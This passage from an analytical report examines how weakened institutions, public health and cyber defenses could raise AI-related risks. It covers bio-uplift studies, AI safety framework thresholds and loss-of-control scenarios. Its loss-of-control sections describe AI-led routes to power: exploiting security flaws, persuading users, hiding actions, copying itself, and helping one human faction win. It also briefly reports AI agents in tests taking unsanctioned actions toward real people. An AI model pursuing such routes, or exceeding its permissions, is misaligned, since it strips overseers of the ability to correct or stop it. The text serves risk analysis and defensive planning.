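A change in the bacterium may also have contributed. One group of closely related strains caused most of the Russian cases, but Skogen, Cherkasova and colleagues (2002) found in *Molecular Characterization of Corynebacterium diphtheriae isolates, Russia, 1957–1987* that this group had been circulating in Russia for at least five years before the epidemic. Epidemics in several Central Asian countries involved a different type of the bacterium. A new strain therefore can't explain the whole epidemic, though it might have made the Russian part worse.

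Comparisons with neighboring countries suggest that vaccination limited the spread of diphtheria. Estonia had vaccinated most of its adults between 1985 and 1987, and it had 19 cases in the worst year, 1995. Latvia, next door, had 369, more than eleven times as many per person. Travelers repeatedly brought diphtheria into Poland and Finland, but it hardly spread there. Both countries had kept childhood vaccination rates very high, although many adults in most of Europe were susceptible. These countries also differed in wealth and in how many refugees they received, so vaccination may not explain the whole difference.

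Regaining control took several years. Russian officials at first concentrated on children and on adults in high-risk jobs, and did not order vaccination of all adults until 1993. Manufacturers then had to expand production of the adult vaccine, from fewer than 6 million doses in 1992 to nearly 80 million in 1994 and 1995. Health workers vaccinated people at their workplaces and later went from house to house, reaching 70 million Russian adults in three years. Cases in Russia fell by 10% in 1995 and by 62% in 1996. The other countries needed international donors to buy and deliver vaccine.

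All of this depended on the Soviet network of local clinics and public health centers, which had survived the collapse. The network was short of money but still had its staff, who could act quickly once they had vaccine and a plan. A country that had lost those staff too would have needed longer.

This is a clear example of absolute decline, since the vaccine still worked and the disease was not new. The case probably makes a deliberate attack look easier to contain than it would be. A new pathogen might have no vaccine, in which case a government could not end the epidemic by restoring an old vaccination program. The death toll, in a region of almost 300 million people, was also far below the several million required by the stricter definitions of catastrophe.

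### Cuts and rebuilding since 2025

Some of the same early signs have appeared in the United States. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of kindergartners fully vaccinated against measles fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25, below the 95% that health officials usually aim for. The country had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most since 1992.

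The federal government also reduced its own capacity. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut 10,000 jobs, about 2,400 of them at the CDC. Together with earlier departures, this would shrink the department from 82,000 employees to 62,000. The department said the reorganization would save $1.8 billion a year and remove duplication. It later brought back several hundred of the CDC employees. Also in March, the department moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, saying the pandemic was over. States had been using the grants for testing, disease monitoring and vaccination. A federal court blocked the cancellations in the states that sued.

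In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop messenger RNA vaccines. It argued that these vaccines protect poorly against upper respiratory infections and said it would fund other types. It had already announced $500 million for vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses. The main objection to the decision is that manufacturers can design a messenger RNA vaccine soon after scientists publish a pathogen's genetic sequence, which matters most when a disease is new. Other funders have replaced a little of the money. In December 2025 CEPI, an international foundation for epidemic vaccines, offered up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of a bird flu vaccine that had lost American support.

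International cooperation has weakened in some ways and strengthened in others. President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025, citing the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, political influence from member states and the size of American payments. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion. But in May 2025 its members adopted their first pandemic agreement, although they left the rules for sharing pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines to later negotiations.

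Stockpiles are harder to track because governments seldom publish their full contents and because medicines expire, so a stockpile can shrink even if nobody decides to cut it. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that Australia might benefit from stronger stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies.

Like the figures on CISA's staff cuts, these numbers measure the resources that go into a defense, not how well it works. They would be much more worrying alongside evidence that health departments now take longer to recognize an outbreak or vaccinate a city.

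### Do preparedness scores predict deaths?

The best-known attempt to measure national preparedness is the Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, just before COVID-19. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: prevention, detection, response, health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes effective government, inequality and public confidence.

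The COVID-19 pandemic seemed to discredit the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on how prepared they are for epidemics. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that countries with higher scores tended to have more reported deaths per person by July 2020, not fewer, though the correlation was weak (0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match). *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) based its negative conclusion only on members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

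Part of the explanation is that well-prepared countries are better at counting their dead. Ledesma and colleagues estimate that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths through 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa reported about 9%. With that gap in reporting, the same true death rate would look about eight times higher in high-income countries. Rich countries also have older populations, and COVID-19 killed mostly older people.

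The relationship between countries' Global Health Security Index scores and their deaths also changed during the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked it in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores were associated with more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher scores were associated with fewer deaths.

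*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) corrected for differences in age and in how deaths were counted across 183 countries. It compared each country's estimated excess deaths (deaths above the normal level) with the number expected from its age structure. Before the age correction, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was close to zero. Afterward it was −0.39, and a relationship remained after adjusting for national income. But the relationship did not appear with excess-death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of the researchers had helped produce the index.

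Even after correcting for age and underreporting in 177 countries, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. It used the same institute's modeled data as the 2023 study, so different data probably aren't the main reason the two disagree. But it adjusted for more factors, including body weight, smoking and air pollution, and analyzed infections and deaths among the infected separately.

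National income also complicates the evidence. Jang and colleagues found that higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 across all 59 countries. Within advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant in most years. The index may therefore partly measure how rich and well governed a country is. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a moderate effect easy to miss, and the sample included few poor countries.

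*The Global Health Security Index*, a larger analysis by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, separated islands from other places. Outside the islands, a higher score on the index still predicted fewer deaths after adjusting for income and corruption. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher was associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000. On islands, the score did not predict mortality, which averaged less than a third of the level elsewhere. Many islands had closed their borders, which kept the virus away from health systems that were sometimes weak.

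Later evidence suggests a real but modest link between preparedness and survival, and the link is stronger for some parts of the index than for others. In the 2023 analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with deaths, before adjustment for income. The correlation was −0.03 for emergency response operations and −0.12 for practicing response plans. Studies by Jang and colleagues and by Boyd and colleagues also found that the risk environment was the most important category, and Jang's study found that early detection mattered too. A country could write excellent emergency plans and still do badly if its government can't carry them out.

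Trust appears to be part of this. Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections in countries where people trusted their government and one another. If the link were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40%. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, found that both kinds of trust were associated with fewer deaths in mainly advanced countries, and found little evidence that authoritarian governments did better. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found the same pattern for social trust within one country.

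Trusting societies also tend to be less unequal and less corrupt, so none of this proves that trust prevents infections. But the explanation is plausible. Contact tracing works only if people answer the phone and say who they met, and Soviet parents who distrusted their government kept their children from being vaccinated.

All these studies compare different countries, so they can't show what happens when one country's capacity falls. The diphtheria case is better evidence of this, but it is only one case.

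### Screening orders for DNA

Many companies that make DNA to order for researchers check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is legitimate. This screening is one of the few defenses that someone misusing AI might have to get past, because a chatbot can give advice but can't supply materials, and the screening works the same way however much the customer knows.

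In the United States, the checks have depended on companies' own choices and on conditions attached to federal research money. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, with the stated aim of making screening more comprehensive and easier to verify. The deadline passed that August without a replacement. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan also called for mandatory screening by suppliers to federally funded institutions and a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

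Under voluntary screening, one careless supplier can undo the caution of the others. A rule that applies only to buyers with federal grants leaves out private customers, who probably matter most here. The screening software also has to keep up with AI. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI design tools had exposed a gap in widely used screening programs. The team had worked with the software's makers on a fix that caught most, but not all, of what the programs had missed. If the makers stopped updating the programs, screening would fall behind AI design tools even if every company kept checking every order.

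### How much AI helps a novice

AI models have become very good at answering biology questions. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little background in biology who could use AI were about four times as accurate as those who couldn't on computer-based tasks from eight sets of test questions.

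*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on AI assistance with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with some of their safety filters off. The novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, working without human guidance on tasks that model a sensitive workflow.

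Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core of the workflow. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. From the pooled results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI slightly reduced success) to 2.62. The models often made mistakes in the more technical planning. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

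The experiment is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that AI had no effect. A trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate, because so few people finished. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back. But the participants received a laboratory and supplies, which a real offender would have to obtain without attracting attention.

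Neither experiment tested people with professional training. They start with the manual skills that novices lacked, so correct advice might help them more.

### Weak response and uncertain uplift

A weaker health system does not make laboratory work easier, so someone who can't complete that work will fail regardless of how well the system functions. Most of the difficulty lies in the task itself, as it did in the attack on Iran's centrifuges. Among the defenses discussed here, only DNA screening and laboratory security add much to that difficulty.

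Public health capacity matters at the next stage, where it limits the harm from an outbreak. A weaker response multiplies any risk that AI has added. Suppose AI makes a deliberate outbreak 1.4 times as likely, and a weaker response doubles the deaths from each one. Expected deaths would then be 2.8 times as high. If AI made an outbreak 2.6 times as likely, they would be 5.2 times as high, and if AI had no effect, they would still double. These numbers are only an illustration, since the figures for AI's effect come from laboratory exercises rather than attacks, and nobody has measured how much the recent cuts would add to a death toll.

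The doubling could also be too low. In the earlier epidemic example, the weaker response led to about 18 times as many cases by the tenth generation of infections, which is far outside the range of plausible uplift in the experiment. Such a large effect occurs only near the point where an outbreak switches from shrinking to growing, because a disease that spreads very easily might overwhelm both responses, and one that barely spreads would die out under either.

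A weak public health response might also make a biological attack more tempting to someone who wants to cause mass harm, but there is little evidence about how such people choose their methods. Natural outbreaks are a firmer reason for concern because they will continue whatever AI can do. A government that lets its response capacity decline is already accepting more deaths from them, while it is still unknown how much AI would help an attacker.

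## Could weak institutions let an AI system gain lasting power?

People can usually repair much of the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic and prepare better for the next one. They could not do this if an AI system gained lasting power, because nobody could shut it down, restrict it or reverse what it had done. The defenders in this case are the people and institutions able to correct the system, such as its developer, its owner, regulators, courts and legislatures. The level of capability it would need to escape their control depends on what it is connected to and how well the defenders do their work.

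*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a system's connections in terms of its deployment context, affordances and permissions. The *deployment context* is what the system is used for and where. An AI that scans old documents for an army is in a very different context from the same AI in a targeting system. *Affordances* are the system's means of acting on the world, such as internet access, and *permissions* are the actions its operators authorize. The playbook focuses on these factors because researchers don't agree on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level.

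An AI may need less skill to misuse a system if it already has access to it. An AI that pays a company's bills could move the company's money with hardly more skill than its job requires, while one with no link to the bank account would have to break in or deceive someone.

To correct a system, somebody has to notice the problem, somebody with authority has to decide what to do, and somebody has to be able to do it. Unlike with layers of defense, a single failure is enough to prevent a correction. If each step independently works 90% of the time, correction succeeds about 73% of the time. If each works 70% of the time, that falls to about 34%. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents under test in July 2026 took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations, and a human maintainer refused one agent's attempt.

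### A state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues expect AI systems to be given more access as they become more capable. Companies and governments gain more by giving important work to better systems, and those that hold back may lose to competitors. The result is a *state of vulnerability*, in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They use "loss of control" for outcomes ranging from great, hard-to-contain damage to human extinction.

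An AI system could gain lasting power by a human-led or an AI-led route. In the human-led route, people connect a capable system to something vital because they misjudge it, accept the risk for the benefits, or feel pressed to keep up with rivals. In the AI-led route, the system gets access nobody meant to give it, for instance by exploiting a security flaw or persuading a user. Weak institutions make both routes easier. An agency with few technical staff may grant access it doesn't understand, and may not notice when that access grows.

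Something then has to trigger the loss of control. This could be *misalignment*, which means that the system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction. Some older language models, for example, explained the word "distribute" when users asked about an unrelated string of letters. Nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, so Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control.

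The word "eventually" is the weak point in this argument. Most malfunctions are harmless, and a dangerous one would still have to withstand every attempt to correct it. If the chance of that were 1% every year, the chance over 50 years would be about 40%. But if it started at 1% and halved each year as safeguards improved, the total chance would never exceed 2%. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, so readers can't tell from their argument which case is more realistic.

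They accept that safeguards might hold off the danger indefinitely, which they call *suspension*, but warn that any change in the system or its use could end the suspension. Maintaining it therefore requires constant testing and monitoring. A government or company could easily cut this work after several years without an incident, as Soviet health authorities relaxed diphtheria vaccination once the disease had become rare.

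### Institutions that need people less

People could also lose control of their institutions without any AI system malfunctioning or trying to take over. Kulveit and colleagues proposed this possibility in 2025 and called it *gradual disempowerment*. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes and criticizes their argument.

Competition first pushes companies to replace workers and managers with AI, because it is cheaper or better and companies that refuse lose business. Governments replace officials in the same way. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to look after their interests. Meanwhile, AI produces more of what people read and watch, which may make it harder for them to organize. Each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist, until people can no longer reverse the process.

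*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a scenario in which people lose their paid work and can no longer afford basic needs. Much of the remedy would then depend on how society uses AI and supports people, rather than on how the AI is designed.

In this account, an AI system only has to do ordinary jobs well enough for an employer to prefer it, and no single system needs to be able to defeat a government. Institutions can also remain effective; in the political part of the argument, AI runs an efficient state in which citizens have no real say. Such a state might have excellent cyber defenses and hospitals, yet offer no protection against humans losing control of it.

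The argument that AI could gain lasting power is hardest to accept when it moves from most people losing influence to everyone losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that even if human work became worthless, some people would still own companies and other assets, and AI could invest the income for them. Governments could also tax AI systems' earnings. The few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep their power, and they could ask AI for advice on how to do so.

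That objection depends on having AI that gives honest advice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives one writer's rough estimate that, if researchers had solved technical alignment, the disempowerment of all humans would be about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Concentration of power does seem better supported than the disempowerment of all humans, since it needs fewer people to act against their own interests. It could be just as permanent for everyone outside the small group in charge.

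Competition might push leaders to give up control to AI. Suppose two rival companies use equally good AI, but one requires human approval for every major decision and the other doesn't. If approval takes days and the market moves in minutes, the company that doesn't require it will probably win. But a government could require human approval at both companies, and two governments could agree on the same rule. How much control leaders give up therefore depends on whether institutions can still make and enforce such rules when competition gives companies and governments a reason to resist them.

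Jedlička's main objection is that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did so in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly over AI. The European Union, China and the United States also have very different laws and political systems, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely. But Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, so this history is better evidence that people will resist AI than that they will succeed.

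### When separate harms add up

A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that make one another worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how AI might cause one in a world that initially looks much like today's, with many centers of power, change slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agents trying to expand without limit.

First, AI causes several harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. These harms then weaken society's ability to respond, so each does more damage than it would alone. Finally, the combined damage grows into a catastrophe, by which Bales means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

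Bales describes four ways the harms might weaken the response. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and reduce *state capacity*, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, as COVID-19 did in Britain's health system. Wealthy people could protect themselves with private hospitals and guarded neighborhoods, and feel less need to fix public services. Disinformation could make it harder to agree on what was wrong.

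The second of these is a form of overload. Suppose an emergency agency can handle ten incidents a month. It could cope with seven cyberattacks or seven industrial accidents. If seven of each happened every month, four incidents a month would go unhandled, and the backlog would reach 48 after a year. Someone studying either problem alone would conclude that the agency had capacity to spare.

A polycrisis could also make it easier for an AI system to take over. If a few organizations held most of the power and had handed much of their work to AI, a system would already control a great deal before it tried to take over. A distracted and divided society would be slower to recognize the danger and agree on a response. Bales argues that both effects would let a less capable system succeed and, by making an attempt less risky, reduce how strongly a system would need to want power in order to try.

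Bales calls the final step, from interacting harms to permanent catastrophe, speculative. This step also has the least historical support, since societies often recover from several crises at once. The former Soviet states, for example, brought diphtheria under control despite political collapse and shortages. Bales also sets aside cases in which AI strengthens defenses or one harm reduces another, as a serious AI accident might if it led to rules that prevent worse ones. There is good evidence that crises can weaken a defender, but how often that weakness becomes permanent is unknown.

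### Small forces and large empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2020) describes three historical cases of a small force taking power from a much larger one. The Aztec empire had several million people when Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he and his allies captured its capital. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

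The defenders in all three cases were divided. Many peoples under or near Aztec rule resented it, the Incas were fighting a civil war, and Afonso used conflicts between local rulers. Disease also struck the Aztecs and the Incas. Kokotajlo nevertheless attributes the conquests mainly to a moderate advantage in technology and to better strategy and diplomacy. He concludes that an AI system might take over with only a modest advantage and a tiny share of the world's resources.

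The number of local allies weakens the claim that these forces were small. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, so the Spanish made up about 1% of their own side. The war was partly a revolt that the Spanish led and later betrayed. This makes the precedent less impressive militarily but more relevant to weak institutions. An AI system might likewise gain power by helping one human faction defeat another, and the winners might realize too late how much they depended on it.

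The effect of technology is harder to separate from the other factors. The Aztecs and Incas had no horses, steel armor or guns. Kokotajlo replies that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would probably not have conquered Mexico, but nobody can test that intuition. Afonso's campaign is better evidence, because some of the enemy forces had more cannons than the Portuguese did. But the Portuguese still had somewhat better ships and armor, and holding ports is a smaller task than ruling an empire.

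Critics of the argument have focused on disease. In response, Kokotajlo at first limited the conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", then removed the limit after reading three long histories. The dispute depends on how much power a state loses when its people die. If an epidemic killed 90% of an empire of ten million, the survivors would still outnumber Pizarro's soldiers by almost 6,000 to one, so by numbers alone the Spanish victory would still need explaining. But if the dead included the emperor, the heir and many commanders, the state might lose far more than 90% of its ability to act, because the survivors would have no one to organize them.

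Three successes may also be a selective sample. Kokotajlo answers that the first two cases led to a prediction of a third, and that a search then turned up Afonso's. That is some protection against cherry-picking, but estimating a success rate would also require a list of failures. Bales mentions that the Spanish found it easier to conquer parts of South America, where a few rulers held most of the power, than North America, where power was spread out. One explanation is that the Spanish could gain a great deal in the south by capturing a single ruler. If so, a strong central government can be a poor defense when seizing its center gives an attacker control of everything.

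The cases support a narrower conclusion than Kokotajlo's. The defenders were divided in all three, but disease played no part in Afonso's success, so division has better support as a general cause. None of the cases shows that a modest advantage would be enough against a healthy and united opponent.

### The middle range of capability

Some people think that a sufficiently capable AI system would defeat even the strongest institution. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, attribute this view to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that a superintelligence could outsmart any attempt to contain it. If this view is right, an institution's strength would matter only against systems of intermediate capability, since a very weak system would fail against almost any institution.

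The contest function used earlier for cyberattacks produces the same pattern. With $m = 2$, a decline in defense from 100 to 60 has these effects:

| Capability of the AI system | Chance of success against a defense of 100 | Chance of success against a defense of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 50% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99.6% |

The decline adds 24 percentage points in the middle row and at most two in the others, though even two points may matter a great deal when the harm is permanent.

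The time AI spends in the middle range matters just as much. Against a defense of 100, the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% as capability grows ninefold, from about 33 to 300. This would take about 25 months if capability doubled every 8 months, and about 15 months if it doubled every 4.7. These figures are only an illustration, because the doubling times come from AISI's tests of cyber tasks and no comparable measure exists for escaping human control. They also assume that the defense stays at 100.

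Even a short middle range could matter, because institutions that still work during it can decide whether anyone builds a more capable system and what it may connect to. The range may also begin sooner than people expect. Dubber and Lazar argue that loss of control doesn't require superintelligence. They are concerned about autonomous cyber weapons that governments might build to attack power and water supplies. Unlike an armed robot, which eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, software that escapes control can copy itself and keep going. When they wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that any government had deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind.

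### Regaining control

Whether anyone can stop an AI system depends partly on how people have built the things it needs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says control is lost when AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". People need a response plan for the "extremely costly" cases, but no plan can help once regaining control is impossible, so they have to change the conditions in advance to deal with that possibility.

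Gruetzemacher argues that better-designed infrastructure can move a case from impossible to extremely costly. For example, an autonomous machine could reject commands without a cryptographic key built into its hardware, and workers could have a physical way to shut down a power plant. Even a very intelligent system can't reconnect a cable by reasoning alone. Such measures raise the upper limit of the middle range. They don't remove it, because a system might still persuade the people who hold the keys, but persuasion can fail and others may notice the attempt.

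Once a system is out of control, responders would first try to contain it by cutting off what it needs to operate. Gruetzemacher lists data centers, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. Responders would then have to disable the system before restoring any of these, because hidden copies could otherwise start running again.

The right way to contain AI systems depends on what caused the problem. If many systems interact too quickly for people to follow, automatic *circuit breakers* could stop them, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. If a system actively resists, authorities would first isolate particular machines and, if that failed, shut down networks and, at the extreme, electric power.

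Shutting down power could kill many people, so a government might hesitate. Suppose a shutdown would certainly work but would kill 100,000 people, while failing to stop a rogue system would kill 10 million. A government that counted only deaths would act once it thought there was more than a 1% chance that the threat was real. If backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity reduced deaths from a shutdown to 10,000, that threshold would fall to 0.1%. Gruetzemacher makes the same point without the numbers, adding that a credible ability to shut things down might also discourage a system from trying to take over. A country whose basic services are fragile, or whose defenders depend on AI, would find the decision harder.

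Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework, although they come first in any response, and says only that a response should still work when they function poorly. That may be true of a sudden failure that everyone can see, but it is much less plausible when a system quietly gathers resources or when disempowerment is gradual. Gruetzemacher counts gradual disempowerment among the accidental losses of control that circuit breakers should handle. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage, but nobody has proposed an equally clear signal that a government has come to depend too little on its citizens. By the time such a signal appeared, the officials responsible for acting on it might be relying on AI to interpret it.

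## Do AI safety frameworks take the defender into account?

An AI safety framework is a developer's published plan for deciding which model abilities are dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on them. Some capability thresholds in these frameworks refer to how well defended a target is, but very little in the frameworks would clearly make a developer reconsider a model because its potential targets had become weaker.

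### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Koessler and colleagues recommend capability thresholds as a compromise while estimates of risk itself remain unreliable. Developers can more easily measure, and even forecast, the computing power used to train a model, but it is only loosely related to risk. Capability is a better guide, though Koessler and colleagues still call it an "imperfect proxy for risk".

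This proxy leaves out everything beyond the model, including how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well prepared society is. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. They warned that thresholds might be too strict, for instance if society strengthened its defenses. By the same reasoning, thresholds might be too lenient if defenses weakened.

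Practice has since moved some way toward estimating risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, describes estimates of the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. But the risk tiers OpenAI uses for this purpose still describe what a model can do.

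Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on the same proxy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an *inability* argument, in which a developer tests a model on tasks that represent potential misuse. If the model does badly, the developer concludes that it can't cause severe harm and needs no safeguards against misuse. In the notation used earlier, the claim is that the model's capability $c$ is below the required capability $R(D, p)$, but the tests measure only $c$. If the defense $D$ weakens enough, $R$ falls below $c$ and the argument fails, even though the model would get the same test scores.

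### What the thresholds assume about the target

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

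Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The table compares some of these with thresholds from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the frameworks Meta and Microsoft published in 2025.

| Developer and threshold | What the model can do | Defense it assumes |
|---|---|---|
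| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Fairly strong for whole attacks, unstated for finding flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Create working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Strong |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 (cyber) | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with limited security | Weak |
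| Meta, 2025 (cyber) | Automate a full break-in to a company network that follows best practice | Strong |
| Microsoft, 2025 (cyber) | Give significant help with highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Unstated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace one of the few specialists able to develop a new biological or chemical weapon | Unstated, but the harm must be at least comparable to COVID-19 |

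The older Google DeepMind wording best fits the victims of the FortiGate campaign. A threshold based on weak targets gives an earlier warning than one based on strong targets, because a less capable model can reach it. In 2025 Google DeepMind replaced this wording with a threshold based on how much severe harm a model's help is expected to add. In principle the new threshold accounts for the defender, since the same help is expected to do more harm against a weaker defense, but someone has to redo the estimate when the defense changes.

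Anthropic's biological threshold also depends indirectly on the defender. If public health declined, a weapon that would once have caused a contained outbreak might cause harm on the scale of COVID-19. Read literally, the threshold would then cover more weapons, even though neither the AI nor the pathogens had changed. OpenAI makes a similar connection when it justifies its Critical threshold for biology partly by the lack of available "societal safeguards".

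Of these thresholds, Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to addressing the problem of modest capability. It applies when people rely heavily on an AI system with extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system needs only a "moderate" capacity to act on its own and hide what it does. Anthropic calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds because this one depends partly on how a model is used. A company could cross it by giving an existing model more access. The threshold doesn't mention how able people and institutions are to catch the model, though a developer would probably consider its own monitoring when arguing that the model was safe.

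### How a model below the threshold could cause severe harm

In a hypothetical example, a country's 1,000 hospitals each have a score for the strength of their cyber defenses, and a score of 70 or more counts as reasonably hardened. An AI model can automate attacks on hospitals that score up to 50, so it does not meet the part of OpenAI's High threshold that concerns hardened targets.

At first, 50 hospitals score 50 or less. After several years of staff losses and aging equipment, 400 do. Suppose a long computer outage causes an average of five deaths or grave injuries per hospital. An attack on every hospital the model can defeat would have caused 250 deaths or grave injuries at first and would now cause 2,000, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the model still can't defeat a reasonably hardened target, so a test against such targets would give the same result as before.

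The other part of the High threshold, which covers models that automate "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", might still apply to this model. If the hospitals' main weaknesses are reused passwords and exposed login pages, the model can get in without finding any flaw in their software. A cautious reviewer might still count an exposed login page as a vulnerability, but one who read the term more narrowly would not. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it had. The gap is therefore smaller than the wording about hardened targets suggests, but it depends on the reviewer's judgment.

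Whether a decline among hospitals affects the threshold also depends on what "reasonably" means. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the phrase without defining it. If it means a fixed standard, the decline has no effect. If it means what is normal for hospitals, the standard falls as they get worse, and the model could cross the threshold without improving. Even then, the standard would follow the typical hospital. In the example, 600 of the 1,000 hospitals still score above 50, so the norm might hardly change while the number of easy victims grew eightfold.

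Descriptions of OpenAI's levels have varied too. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported that a model could reach High by developing working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", or by helping with complex, stealthy intrusions. That is close to the framework's Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, and used the phrase "well-protected systems". Yet Irregular had seen no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, because a system may be well protected without being fully hardened, but they are hard to compare without definitions of these terms.

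This question no longer matters much for OpenAI's best models. The company had already assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so both models are subject to the stronger safeguards. It matters more for smaller and cheaper models. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a new model that OpenAI derives from one below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have risen significantly, even if potential victims' defenses have weakened.

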